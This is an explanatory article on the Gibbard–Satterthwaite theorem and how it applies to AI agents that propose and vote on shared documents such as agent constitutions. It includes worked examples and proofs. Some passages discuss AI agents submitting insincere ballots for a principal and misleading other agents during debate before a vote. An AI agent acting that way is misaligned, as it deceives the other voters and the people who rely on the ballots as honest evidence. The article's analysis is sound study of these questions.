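# The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and AI agents that vote on a shared document

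## What agents do when they vote on a shared document

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published it in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working independently, in 1975. It applies to voting rules that always pick exactly one winner, leave nothing to chance, choose among three or more possible outcomes, and accept any ranking a voter may have. Under every such rule, either one fixed voter always gets its favourite outcome, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a ranking that differs from its true preferences.

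The theorem applies to any voter that has a ranking of the outcomes and submits a ballot, whether or not that voter is a person. Researchers have begun to let AI agents propose text for a shared document, often a constitution for the agents themselves, and vote on what goes into it. How relevant the theorem is to these agents depends on how well its premises fit them. The agents must be choosing among three or more outcomes, every ranking of those outcomes must be possible, and, less obviously, a language model must have a ranking to report.

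### The agents and their document

An AI agent is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more of it. The model alone answers a request and stops. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and by writing code around it, known as scaffolding, that helps it plan, act and remember what happened. Users often set the goal in ordinary language. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight.

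Memory matters for voting because an agent can carry over what the others argued and how they voted last time. The instructions matter because they may identify the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it votes. Some voting agents have no principal and play a character that a researcher has written.

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) have six agents play a game together, such as one in which each agent decides how many of its tokens to put into a common pool. The agents start with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent may propose up to two amendments. All six vote, and the amendments that win a majority become rules that bind the play that follows. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) has no rounds. Its agents can propose, approve or disapprove a paragraph at any moment, and the document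 updates as they go. In both designs, agents only propose and vote, and a rule that the designers fixed beforehand turns the votes into the current text.

AI agents already vote on shared documents, mostly in simulations. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 sessions in which six or seven characters, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist and a Libertarian, debated a constitution for a community of AI agents and voted on its clauses. One language model played every character in a session. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and wrote their laws as short computer programs. The software checked the programs before the agents voted, and the agents then lived under the result. In *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), agents voted in a virtual town hall, where a proposal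 needed 70 percent approval.

There has also been one trial in a real community, a month-long "popup village" that Edge Esmeralda (2026) planned for Healdsburg, California. Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026) report in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* that residents' agents worked on a "living constitution" in a forum, but the formal decisions agents made for residents were about a community fund, not the constitution's wording.

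### Drafts, ballots and rules

As an example, three agents share a budget of computing time and are writing a charter for it. They agree on everything except how to divide the time, and they are considering three drafts. Draft A gives every agent an equal share, draft B gives priority to the most urgent task, and draft C allocates the time by auction.

Here, a draft is one complete version of the document, not a single paragraph, and so one possible outcome of the vote. There can be far more drafts than paragraphs. For example, if each of ten paragraphs can be included or left out, there are 1,024 possible drafts.

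The agents rank the three drafts as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Agent 2 | B | C | A |
| Agent 3 | C | A | B |

In the usual shorthand, agent 1 has the ranking A>B>C, agent 2 has B>C>A and agent 3 has C>A>B. A ranking gives only the order, so we can tell that agent 1 prefers equal shares to urgency, but not how strongly. For now, we assume that each agent has such a ranking.

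A profile is the list of all three agents' rankings. An agent can rank three drafts in six ways, so three agents can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. The table above shows one of them.

An agent votes by submitting a ballot, which may be a full ranking, a single favourite, or a yes or no to each proposal. Most of the simulations described above use a yes or no, whereas *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of autonomous agents, builds on rules that compare proposals two at a time. As the survey article *Voting Methods* explains, a voter marks the options above some threshold of acceptance on an approval ballot, and a ranking does not contain that threshold. Agent 1, whose ranking is A>B>C, could honestly approve A alone or both A and B. Voters submit full rankings in both the usual form of the theorem and the example.

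A voting rule is a procedure that turns every possible set of ballots into an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats a rule as a table with one row for each possible set of ballots and the group's decision in the last column. Two sets of instructions that fill in that column the same way count as one rule, even if they are written differently. For three agents ranking three drafts, the table has 216 rows, and any of the three drafts could be the decision in each row, so there are 3²¹⁶ possible rules, a number with 104 digits. Nobody could check them one at a time, which is why a theorem about voting rules in general is valuable, as it also covers the rules no one has thought of yet.

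### Sincere ballots and manipulation

The preferences voters declare may differ from the ones they hold. The teaching text *Complexities of Majority Voting* distinguishes the profile of orderings that voters actually hold from what they put on their ballots. A voting rule operates only on the ballots.

A sincere ballot reports the voter's actual ranking. What a voter can achieve with an insincere ballot depends on the voting rule. Suppose the three agents use plurality rule, under which the draft with the most first places wins, and ties go to the draft that comes first alphabetically. If all three vote sincerely, each draft gets one first place and A wins the tie.

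If agent 2 submits C>B>A instead of its true ranking, B>C>A, and the others vote as before, draft C has two first places and wins. Agent 2 gets its second choice instead of its third, A, which would have won if agent 2 had voted sincerely. This is a manipulation, meaning a ballot that differs from the voter's true ranking and produces an outcome the voter prefers, judged by that true ranking.

Only agent 2 has a manipulation at this profile, since a false ballot is a manipulation only if the agent gains from it. Agent 1's favourite, A, already wins, so agent 1 can only lose by voting falsely. Agent 3 prefers C to A, but it already ranks C first and can't do more to help C win. If it ranked B first instead, B would win, and B is the draft it likes least.

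Unlike plurality rule, the Borda count uses each agent's whole ranking, but agent 2's false ballot works under it too. With three drafts, each ballot gives two points to the draft it ranks first, one to the second and none to the last. If every agent votes sincerely, each draft gets three points and A wins the tie again. If agent 2 submits the same false ranking as before, C wins with four points, while A gets three and B gets two.

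A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by manipulation, whatever the others do. It fails this test if a voter can gain at even one of the 216 profiles in the table. Such a failure may matter little in practice, because the profile may be unlikely or the voter may not notice the opportunity.

The theorem assumes that each voter has a ranking, and it concerns whether reporting that ranking truthfully is always in the voter's interest. People often misread it as assuming that voters are sincere or predicting that they will lie. Even if training had made Agent 2 so honest that it would never submit a false ballot, plurality rule would still not be strategy-proof, because the opportunity to gain from a false ballot would remain. For the same reason, a trial in which every agent votes sincerely cannot show that a rule is strategy-proof. *AgentCity* makes a related criticism of earlier work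 on ranked voting among language-model agents, which tested the rules only with sincere agents.

If agent 2 votes on behalf of a principal whose ranking is B>C>A, the false ballot serves that person better than the true one, so a loyal agent has a reason to submit it. In this case, the voting rule creates a conflict between serving the principal and being honest with the other voters.

### Three things a community may want

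A community that lets agents vote on its document may want to be sure that no single agent decides the outcome. A rule is dictatorial, in the theorem's sense, if the same voter's favourite among the possible outcomes wins at every profile. In the plurality vote above, agent 1 got its favourite draft, but agent 1 is not a dictator, because C would have won if agents 2 and 3 had both put it first. Casting the deciding vote in a close count doesn't make an agent a dictator either.

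The absence of a dictator is therefore a weak guarantee. A rule that gives agent 1 three votes and the others two each has no dictator, since agents 2 and 3 can together outvote agent 1. A community that cares about equality among its agents, or among their principals, needs a stronger condition.

It may also want a rule under which no agent gains by misreporting, partly because ballots are evidence of what the agents think. After agent 2's manipulation, anyone who reads the count will conclude that two of the three agents think an auction is the best way to divide the computing time, when only one does. A strategy-proof rule also saves effort, because an agent needs to know only its own ranking. Under any other rule, an agent may gain by working out how the rest will vote, and an agent that is better at this has an advantage unrelated to the merits of its proposals.

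The community may also want the document to stop changing. A document is stable if, given the voters' preferences, no further vote allowed by the rule would replace it. Agents and people plan around a constitution, which is hard if its text changes every few turns.

The example also shows that voting can be unstable even when no agent misreports its preferences. Suppose the charter starts as draft A, and each draft stays in force until a majority prefers another. Agent 3 proposes C, which replaces A because agents 2 and 3 prefer it. Agent 2 then proposes B, which agents 1 and 2 prefer to C. Agent 1 proposes A, which agents 1 and 3 prefer to B, so the original draft returns. Each agent has won two votes and lost one, and each has grounds for starting another round. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia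 of Philosophy illustrates it with the same three rankings, each held by a third of a group.

Every vote in that cycle was sincere, so training the agents to be more honest would not help. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not explain the cycle either. It concerns rules that pick one winner from a single set of ballots, and it shows a conflict between avoiding a dictator and never rewarding misreporting. It does not cover whether a text that agents can reopen will ever settle.

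A rule can satisfy some of the three wishes and fail another. If the charter is always agent 1's favourite, the text is stable as long as agent 1's ranking doesn't change. Nobody gains by misreporting, because agent 1 gets its favourite by telling the truth and the other ballots have no effect. But this rule makes agent 1 a dictator. If the community instead holds a single plurality vote and then locks the text, there is no dictator and the document is final, but agent 2 can manipulate the vote.

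The wishes can also conflict, because a rule that produces a final text can give an agent a reason to misreport its preferences. Suppose the community ends the cycle by allowing only two votes, first A against C and then the winner against B. If everyone votes sincerely, C beats A, B beats C, and the charter settles on B, which agent 3 ranks last. If agent 3 instead votes for A in the first round, against its own favourite, A beats C and then B, and agent 3 gets its second choice.

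## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

In the two-round vote on the charter, agent 3 gained by voting against its own favourite. The community could try a different order, voting first between A and B, then between the winner and C. If all three agents vote sincerely, A beats B with the votes of agents 1 and 3, and C then beats A with the votes of agents 2 and 3. The winner is C, the draft agent 1 likes least.

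Agent 1 can prevent this by voting for B in the first round, although it prefers A. B wins that round with the votes of agents 1 and 2, then beats C with the same two votes, so agent 1 gets its second choice instead of its third. If the agents submit full rankings and software works out both rounds from them, agent 1 gets the same result by submitting B>A>C instead of its true ranking, A>B>C.

One order remains, and it fails too.

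| First round | Second round | Winner if all are sincere | Who can gain | Winner after the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | Winner against B | B | Agent 3 | A |
| A against B | Winner against C | C | Agent 1 | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | Agent 2 | C |

Plurality rule and the Borda count also let an agent gain by misreporting its preferences at this profile. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rule, even one with more rounds or a cleverer system of points, can prevent such gains at every profile unless the designer gives up one of the theorem's premises or accepts a dictator.

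### The statement

A voting rule is a function f that takes a profile (P₁, …, Pₙ), where Pᵢ is voter i's ranking, and returns one draft. Voter i can manipulate f at that profile if, for some other ballot Pᵢ′, f(P₁, …, Pᵢ′, …, Pₙ) is ranked above f(P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ) in Pᵢ. Rankings here contain no ties, which keeps the argument short, although Gibbard's version allows ties.

The theorem applies to voting rules that always pick exactly one draft, never use chance, have at least three attainable drafts, and allow voters to hold any ranking. If no voter can manipulate such a rule at any profile, then the rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the attainable drafts wins at every profile.

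The theorem requires a voting rule to choose a single winner without using chance. Endriss (2024) points out in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that no natural voting rule meets this requirement until someone adds a way of breaking ties. Ties can be broken alphabetically but not by a coin toss, since rules that use chance need a separate theory, which Gibbard (1977) began in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*. The requirement applies to the rule, not to the voters, so a language model whose answers vary from run to run does not violate it.

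Allowing a rule to return several tied winners does little to avoid the theorem. To study manipulation of such a rule, we need to know how voters compare sets of drafts. An optimist judges a set by its best draft and a pessimist by its worst. Endriss presents a result by Duggan and Schwartz for rules with three or more options, each of which can be the sole winner at some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain from a false ballot under a rule of this kind, then one particular voter's favourite is always among the winners.

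A draft is attainable if it wins at some profile. The theorem depends on how many drafts are attainable, not on how many the agents can imagine. If only two are attainable, a simple majority vote between them has no dictator, and it is strategy-proof because voting for the draft you like less can only help that draft win. Each round of the two-round vote above is such a majority vote and would be strategy-proof on its own. Together, the two rounds make three drafts attainable, and agent 1 can use the first round to choose which draft C will face in the second.

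The unrestricted domain means that the rule must work for every ranking a voter could have, so in the example it must work for all 216 profiles. If designers can't exclude any rankings in advance, a guarantee that no agent will ever gain from a false ballot has to cover them all, even if the agents don't actually hold all of them.

The last premise, strategy-proofness, must hold for every voter at every profile. It requires no assumption about which ballot a voter will submit.

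The converse is also true, since nobody can gain by misreporting under a dictatorial rule. With three agents and three drafts, exactly three of the 3²¹⁶ possible rules are therefore strategy-proof and leave every draft attainable, namely the dictatorships of each agent.

Ninjbat (2012), in *Another Direct Proof for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, found an equivalent statement that makes the theorem easier to understand. If a strategy-proof rule has at least three options and a draft wins whenever everyone ranks it first, then at any profile, a voter whose favourite has not won cannot change the winner, even though these voters would most like to.

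### From conjecture to theorem

The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured the result in 1961. In *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, Salles recalls coming across it as a passing remark in the first pages of their paper, where they wrote that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which strategic voting can never benefit a voter.

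Gibbard proved the theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). Satterthwaite had reached the same result in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish it in its original form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. The version he published in 1975 connected the result to Arrow's theorem.

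Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is about procedures that combine voters' rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required that the group rank X above Y whenever every voter does, and that the group's order of X and Y depend only on how the voters order those two. If there are three or more options and voters may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. Gibbard starts with a strategy-proof voting rule and builds such a procedure from it. To compare X and Y, he moves both to the top of every ballot, keeps each voter's order of the two, and checks which one the rule picks. The resulting procedure meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, and that voter is also a dictator under the voting rule.

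### The proof for two voters

A proof that does not use Arrow's theorem is easier to follow. *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (Sen, 2001) uses induction on the number of voters. Sen proves the theorem for two voters, then shows that if it holds for some number of voters, it holds for one more. For the two-voter case, the argument below uses a shorter proof from *A new induction proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Bandhu and Kumar, 2025).

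From here on, we assume that the rule is strategy-proof and that at least three drafts are attainable. The letters stand for any drafts, and there may be more than three drafts. Voters 1 and 2 may have any rankings, unlike agents 1 and 2 in the example. Nearly every step shows that the rule can't pick a certain draft, because if it did, a voter with a certain ranking would gain from a false ballot.

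If the rule is strategy-proof, we can remove the drafts that never win from every ballot. Suppose one voter switches between two ballots that list the other drafts in the same order, and the winner changes from X to Y. Both ballots rank X and Y in the same order. If Y is higher, a voter whose true ranking is the old ballot gains by submitting the new one. If X is higher, a voter whose true ranking is the new ballot gains by submitting the old one. Either case contradicts strategy-proofness, so the winner can't have changed.

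If A is winning and one voter switches to a ballot that ranks A first, A still wins, however that voter rearranges the other drafts. Otherwise, a voter whose true ranking was the new ballot could get its favourite, A, by submitting the old one. We will use this fact several times and call it promotion.

Promotion implies unanimity, meaning that if all voters rank A first, A wins. Since A is attainable, it wins at some profile. From that profile, we can reach any profile in which all voters rank A first by replacing one ballot at a time. Each new ballot ranks A first, so by promotion A wins after every replacement, including the last. Sen assumes unanimity. Satterthwaite derived it from strategy-proofness, by an argument that Eichinger (2009) sets out in the lecture slides *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*.

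Step 1. Let voter 1 rank A first and B second, and let voter 2 rank B first and A second. The winner must be A or B. If it were any other draft, voter 1 could submit a ballot with B first. Both ballots would then have B first, and B would win by unanimity, which voter 1 would prefer. Suppose that A wins. (If B wins, the rest of the argument works with the two voters exchanged, and voter 2 turns out to be the dictator.)

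Step 2. A wins whenever voter 1 ranks A first and voter 2 ranks B first. Keep voter 1's ranking from step 1 and let voter 2 submit any other ballot with B first. The winner is A or B, because voter 1 could still get B by putting it first. It can't be B, because then voter 2 could have gained in step 1 by submitting this ballot. So A wins. If voter 1 switches to any other ballot with A first, A still wins by promotion.

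Step 3 is to show that A wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, whatever voter 2 submits. Suppose that some ballot from voter 2 made another draft, D, win instead. If voter 2's true ranking had B first and D above A (D may be B itself), a sincere vote would make A win, by step 2, but submitting that ballot would make D win, which voter 2 prefers. That would be a manipulation, so no such ballot exists.

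Step 4. Voter 1 has the same power over every other draft. Let X be any draft except A, and let Y be a draft that is neither A nor X. Let voter 1 rank X first and Y second, and let voter 2 rank Y first and X second. As in step 1, either X or Y wins. If Y won, steps 2 and 3 with the voters exchanged would show that Y wins whenever voter 2 ranks it first. But A wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, and the rule can't pick both when voter 1 ranks A first and voter 2 ranks Y first. So X wins, and by steps 2 and 3 it wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first. Since X could be any other draft, voter 1 is a dictator.

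Two voters ranking three drafts can produce 36 profiles. The next table shows how the argument determines the outcome for each one. Each cell represents four profiles.

| | Voter 2 ranks A first | Voter 2 ranks B first | Voter 2 ranks C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 ranks A first | A, by unanimity | A, by step 2 | A, by step 3 |
| Voter 1 ranks B first | B, by step 4 | B, by unanimity | B, by step 4 |
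| Voter 1 ranks C first | C, by step 4 | C, by step 4 | C, by unanimity |

The only free choice was in step 1, where the rule had to favour one of the two voters in a single disagreement, and the rest of the proof followed from that choice.

Only step 4 needs a third draft. Suppose there are only two drafts, A and B, and the rule adopts A unless both voters prefer B. Voter 1 gets A whenever it wants A, as in step 3, but so does voter 2, and neither can get B alone. This rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator, and the proof can't rule it out because there is no third draft to use as Y.

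### Adding more voters

Now suppose the theorem holds for n voters, where n ≥ 2, and consider a rule for n + 1 voters. Requiring voters 1 and 2 to submit the same ballot gives a rule for n voters, with the pair counted as one.

The smaller rule inherits unanimity from the original and is also strategy-proof. A voter outside the pair has the same options as before, so it can't gain by misreporting. The members of the pair share a true ranking, and a switch to a shared false ballot can be split into two steps, with voter 1 switching first and voter 2 second. Because the original rule is strategy-proof, neither voter's switch from its true ranking to the false ballot can lead to a draft that the true ranking places higher, so the two switches together can't either.

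We assumed that the theorem holds for this number of voters, so the smaller rule has a dictator. The dictator is either a voter outside the pair or the pair itself.

Suppose a voter outside the pair, say voter 3, dictates the outcome whenever voters 1 and 2 submit the same ballot. Then voter 3 must also be a dictator under the original rule. If it weren't, there would be a profile at which voter 3's favourite is A but another draft, B, wins. If voter 1 copied voter 2's ballot at this profile, the pair would agree and A would win. Voter 1 can't gain by doing that, because the rule is strategy-proof, so voter 1 must rank B above A. Now suppose that voter 2 copies voter 1's ballot instead. The pair agrees again, so A wins. But if this ballot were voter 2's true ranking, voter 2 would prefer B and could get it by submitting its original ballot, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

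If the pair is the dictator, fixing all the other voters' ballots leaves a rule for voters 1 and 2 alone. Neither voter can manipulate this rule, since the same manipulation would work on the original rule. It also satisfies unanimity. If voters 1 and 2 submit the same ballot, their shared favourite wins, and by promotion it still wins if voter 2 switches to a different ballot with the same favourite. By the two-voter proof, one of them is a dictator as long as the other ballots stay fixed.

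We still have to show that the other voters can't transfer this power from voter 1 to voter 2 by changing their ballots. Suppose they can, and let them change one at a time. At some point one voter, say voter 3, makes the transfer by switching from an old ballot to a new one. Pick two drafts, X and Y, such that the old ballot ranks Y above X. Let voter 1 rank X first and voter 2 rank Y first. Then X wins with voter 3's old ballot, and Y wins with the new one. A voter 3 whose true ranking is the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategy-proof. The same voter therefore dictates at every profile, which completes the proof.

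Sen points out that his induction can't start from one voter, for whom the theorem is trivial, because the last case uses the two-voter result. Bandhu and Kumar do start from one voter, by building steps 1 to 4 into the induction itself.

The proof does not use the whole unrestricted domain. It needs voters who rank particular drafts first and second, but it doesn't depend on how they order the rest. Sen observes that the proof works if, for every two drafts X and Y, a voter may rank X first and Y second. With three drafts, this condition requires all six rankings. With the 1,024 drafts that ten optional paragraphs produce, it requires about a million rankings, while the number of rankings in the unrestricted domain has 2,640 digits. Bandhu and Kumar extend their proof to an even smaller set, with two rankings for each draft, or 2,048 in all.

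A restriction on rankings can allow a strategy-proof rule without a dictator only if it excludes some combination of first and second choices. Someone designing a vote on a document therefore can't avoid the theorem just by showing that most conceivable rankings are bizarre and that no agent would ever hold them.

### Other kinds of ballot

The theorem as stated covers voting rules in which each ballot is a ranking. Agents that vote on documents more often answer yes or no, approve several options, or give scores. Gibbard's 1973 article also covers these procedures, because it derives the voting theorem from a more general one.

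The general theorem is about game forms. Vlek's slides *Allan Gibbard* (2009), which cover the article's definitions, describe a game form as a function g that takes one strategy from each player and returns an outcome. A strategy can be anything the rules allow a player to do. In a procedure with several rounds, it is a complete plan that covers every situation the player might face. A strategy is dominant for a player with a given ranking if it gives a result at least as good as any other strategy would, whatever the other players do. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking the player might hold. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, here meaning a player who can force any of the outcomes by choosing the right strategy.

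The theorem about voting rules follows. A strategy-proof voting rule is straightforward, because its strategies are rankings and the sincere ballot is always dominant. Some voter can therefore force any attainable draft. That voter's sincere ballot must give it its favourite attainable draft, since no other ballot can do better.

Conversely, we can derive the general theorem from the one just proved. Suppose a game form with at least three outcomes is straightforward. If each player has a program that takes the player's ranking as input and plays a dominant strategy for it, the game form and the programs together make up a voting rule. This rule is strategy-proof because, given a player's true ranking, the program plays a strategy that no other can beat.

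Every outcome of the game form is still attainable when all players use dominant strategies. If some set of strategies leads to outcome X, we can replace them one at a time with strategies that are dominant for players who rank X first. Each replacement must leave that player at least as well off as before, so the outcome is still X. The voting rule therefore has a dictator.

That voter can also force any outcome X in the original game form, by playing its dominant strategy for a ranking with X first. Suppose the others had strategies that led to a different outcome Y. We could replace those strategies one at a time with dominant strategies for rankings with Y first, and the outcome would still be Y. But every strategy would then come from the programs, so the outcome would have to be X because that voter is the dictator under the voting rule, which is a contradiction.

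Approval voting shows what the general theorem adds. Suppose each agent may approve any number of drafts, the draft with the most approvals wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Agent 1 ranks the drafts A>B>C. If agent 2 approves only B and agent 3 approves only C, agent 1 should approve only A, which then wins a three-way tie. If agent 1 also approved B, B would win. If agent 2 instead approves both B and C, while agent 3 still approves only C, agent 1 should approve both A and B, so that B ties with C and wins. If agent 1 approved only A, C would win.

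Neither of agent 1's ballots is false. In both, it approves its favourite and never approves a draft while rejecting one it likes better. Vlek notes that a game form doesn't specify which strategy is honest, so we can't speak of manipulation until we specify that. With approval or score ballots, the theorem is therefore less about lying than about guessing how others will vote. Agent 1 can't choose its best ballot from its ranking alone, because the best ballot also depends on what agents 2 and 3 do.

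Blin and Satterthwaite (1977), in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, proved that under every procedure without a dictator, voters can't always choose their ballots from their own preferences alone. They also concluded that one voter can influence another's ballot by misleading it about the other voters' preferences. Agents that debate a document before voting on it have plenty of opportunity to do this. Training them to fill in ballots honestly would not remove the opportunity, because the deception would take place in the debate.

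The general theorem also covers whole amendment procedures, such as one in which agents propose changes and vote on them for a fixed number of rounds. A strategy is then a plan for what to propose and how to vote after every possible course of events. The theorem applies if the procedure uses no chance, three or more final texts are possible, and the agents may rank those texts in any order. It also requires that the agents care only about the final text, not, for example, about who proposed it.

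### Frequency, behaviour and equilibrium

The theorem establishes that manipulation is possible at one or more profiles, but not how many, and the number varies by rule. In the vote where A meets B and the winner meets C, some agent can manipulate the result at 24 of the 216 profiles. Under plurality rule with alphabetical tie-breaking, this is possible at 36. Both rules are manipulable, but a community might reasonably prefer the one with fewer opportunities for manipulation. Dividing these counts by 216 gives the probability of a manipulable profile only if every profile is equally likely.

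The theorem also does not imply that voters will use the opportunities they have to manipulate the vote. Agent 1 has to know or guess the other agents' rankings and think one round ahead to find its manipulation in the two-round vote. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons a voter might not manipulate. Which of these apply to an AI agent depends on how its developers built and trained it, and on what it can learn about the other agents.

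When several agents vote strategically at once, we can look for equilibria, which are sets of ballots at which no agent can get a result it prefers by changing only its own ballot. In the same two-round vote, one equilibrium has agent 1 submitting B>A>C and the others voting sincerely. B wins, which is agent 2's favourite, and neither agent 1 nor agent 3 can bring about a result it prefers. It is also an equilibrium for all three agents to submit A>B>C, because A wins every round by three votes to none and no single ballot can change the result. For the same reason, there is an equilibrium in which every ballot ranks C first. Any of the three drafts can therefore win in equilibrium, and the theorem can't be used to predict which one will.

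The theorem does not cover stability. After agent 1's manipulation the charter is B, but agents 1 and 3 both prefer A and could replace B with A if the community allowed another vote. The original conjecture appeared in *Stability in voting* (Dummett and Farquharson, 1961), which was mainly about stability. The paper gives a condition on voters' preferences that is sufficient to make the outcome of a majority vote stable.

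## Voting paragraph by paragraph and choosing along a scale

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that at least three outcomes are attainable and that voters may rank them in any order. Votes on a document can seem to violate both assumptions. Agents usually vote yes or no on one amendment at a time, which seems to leave only two outcomes. They also sometimes vote on a number, such as a spending limit, and many of the possible rankings of numbers would be odd. Where either assumption fails, a community can have a strategy-proof rule without a dictator.

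### A single yes-or-no vote

Suppose the three agents have agreed on everything in their charter except one proposed paragraph, and they vote once on whether to add it. Only two drafts are possible, so majority rule is strategy-proof.

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets three conditions. It treats all voters alike, it treats both options alike, and if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins outright.

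When the number of voters is odd and everyone votes, strategy-proofness can replace the condition about support. If a rule treats three agents alike, its result can depend only on the number of yes votes. If the rule is also strategy-proof, an extra yes can never turn adoption into rejection, since an agent that wanted the paragraph would then gain by voting no. The rule must therefore adopt the paragraph whenever the yes votes reach some threshold. If it also treats adoption and rejection alike, the same number of no votes must be enough to reject the paragraph, so with three agents the threshold must be two.

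A community willing to favour the existing text can choose a higher threshold and keep the vote strategy-proof. Under the 70 percent requirement in *Emergence World*, for example, no agent has a reason to vote against its real preference on a proposal if nothing else depends on the vote.

A vote on one amendment usually takes place alongside votes on others. In the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, an amendment can add, modify or repeal a rule, and six agents proposing two amendments each can produce twelve votes in a single round. If the amendments don't overlap, the round can end in any of 2¹² = 4,096 constitutions. An agent that cares about the constitution as a whole is therefore choosing among thousands of outcomes, even though each ballot offers only two options. The theorem then applies unless something limits how the agent may rank those outcomes.

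### Preferences that separate by paragraph

An agent has separable preferences if whether it wants a paragraph does not depend on which other paragraphs the document contains. Two paragraphs, p and q, allow four drafts: both paragraphs, p alone, q alone and an empty document. If an agent with separable preferences likes the draft with both paragraphs best, it must rank the empty document last, but it can rank p alone and q alone in either order.

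That leaves two rankings for each of the four possible favourites, or 8 of the 24 rankings. With three paragraphs, 384 of 40,320 rankings are separable, fewer than one in a hundred. With four, the share is about one in 780,000. Separability is therefore a strong condition, though it may hold far more often among real agents, which don't pick their rankings at random.

If it does hold, good rules exist, and *Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) describes all of them. Each paragraph has its own list of winning coalitions, which are groups of voters whose support is enough to adopt it. A winning coalition must stay winning when another voter joins. Each voter names the paragraphs it wants, and a paragraph is included in the document if at least one of its winning coalitions supports it.

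Under majority rule with three agents, any two agents form a winning coalition for any paragraph. The winning coalitions can also differ between paragraphs. A charter might require all three agents to support a paragraph on expelling a member, any two for ordinary business, and agent 1 plus one other for anything about security.

These rules are strategy-proof because an agent's vote on p affects only p. An agent with separable preferences that wants p is better off if p is included, whatever happens to the other paragraphs, so voting for p can't hurt. No other kind of rule is strategy-proof if agents may hold any separable ranking and every combination of paragraphs is attainable, though this is harder to prove.

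Plurality voting on whole drafts, for example, can reward an insincere vote. Suppose agent 1 would most like the charter to include both paragraphs, p and q, then p alone, then q alone, then neither. Agent 2's favourite is p alone and agent 3's is neither. If each agent votes for its favourite draft and ties go to the shortest, the charter gets neither paragraph. Agent 1 does better by voting for p alone, which then wins by two votes to one. If the agents vote on each paragraph separately, p passes and q fails, so agent 1 gets the same result by voting sincerely.

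Strategy-proof voting on each paragraph can still produce a document that every agent considers worse than an empty one. Suppose three agents vote on three paragraphs, and each agent dislikes a different paragraph. An agent values each of the two paragraphs it likes at 1 point and the one it dislikes at −3. These preferences are separable, and every paragraph passes by two votes to one. The full document is worth 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 to each agent, while the empty one is worth 0, so all three would prefer to have adopted nothing. No agent can fix this alone, because voting against a paragraph it likes would only lower its total by another point.

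The result for separate paragraphs also assumes that each paragraph is either in or out, but many real disputes are about wording. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) cites a more general theorem by Le Breton and Sen (1999), under which a strategy-proof rule must still decide each component separately if the range of separable preferences is rich enough. If a paragraph has three possible wordings and agents may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the vote on that paragraph. A strategy-proof rule that decides paragraphs separately therefore gives each such paragraph a dictator, though not necessarily the same one.

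### Paragraphs that depend on each other

Now suppose p lets agents borrow computing time from next month's budget, and q requires them to return it. Agent 1 wants both paragraphs, but it prefers no borrowing to borrowing without return. Its ranking, from best to worst, is both, neither, q alone, p alone. On a ballot that lists paragraphs, Agent 1 votes sincerely by naming those in its favourite draft, p and q.

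| | p (borrowing) | q (repayment) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | No | No |
| Result | Adopted, 2–1 | Rejected, 1–2 |

The charter now allows borrowing without repayment, which agent 1 likes least. If agent 1 votes against p, both paragraphs fail and it gets its second choice. The manipulation works because q is sure to fail and agent 1 has the deciding vote on p.

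Any agent whose ranking is not separable has the same opportunity under majority rule. By definition, the agent wants some paragraph in its favourite draft but would leave it out if the other paragraphs were a certain different set, or the reverse. If the other two agents both vote for that set and split on the paragraph, the agent's vote on the paragraph is decisive, and the agent gains by reversing it.

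Preferences about fairness are often inseparable. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that egalitarian priorities about the features of a choice are inseparable except in degenerate cases. Similarly, if one paragraph of a charter gives extra hours to agent 1 and another gives them to agent 2, an egalitarian may want both paragraphs or neither.

An agent needs information to use such an opportunity safely. If agent 1 knew only that agent 3 opposed both paragraphs, voting against p would be risky, because agent 2 might support both, and a sincere vote would then get agent 1 its favourite outcome. Yoshimura calculates how many other ballots a voter must see before some false ballot can help it without any risk of harm. For a paragraph that needs q votes out of n, this number is the smaller of q and n − q + 1. For the whole document, it is the lowest number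 among the paragraphs.

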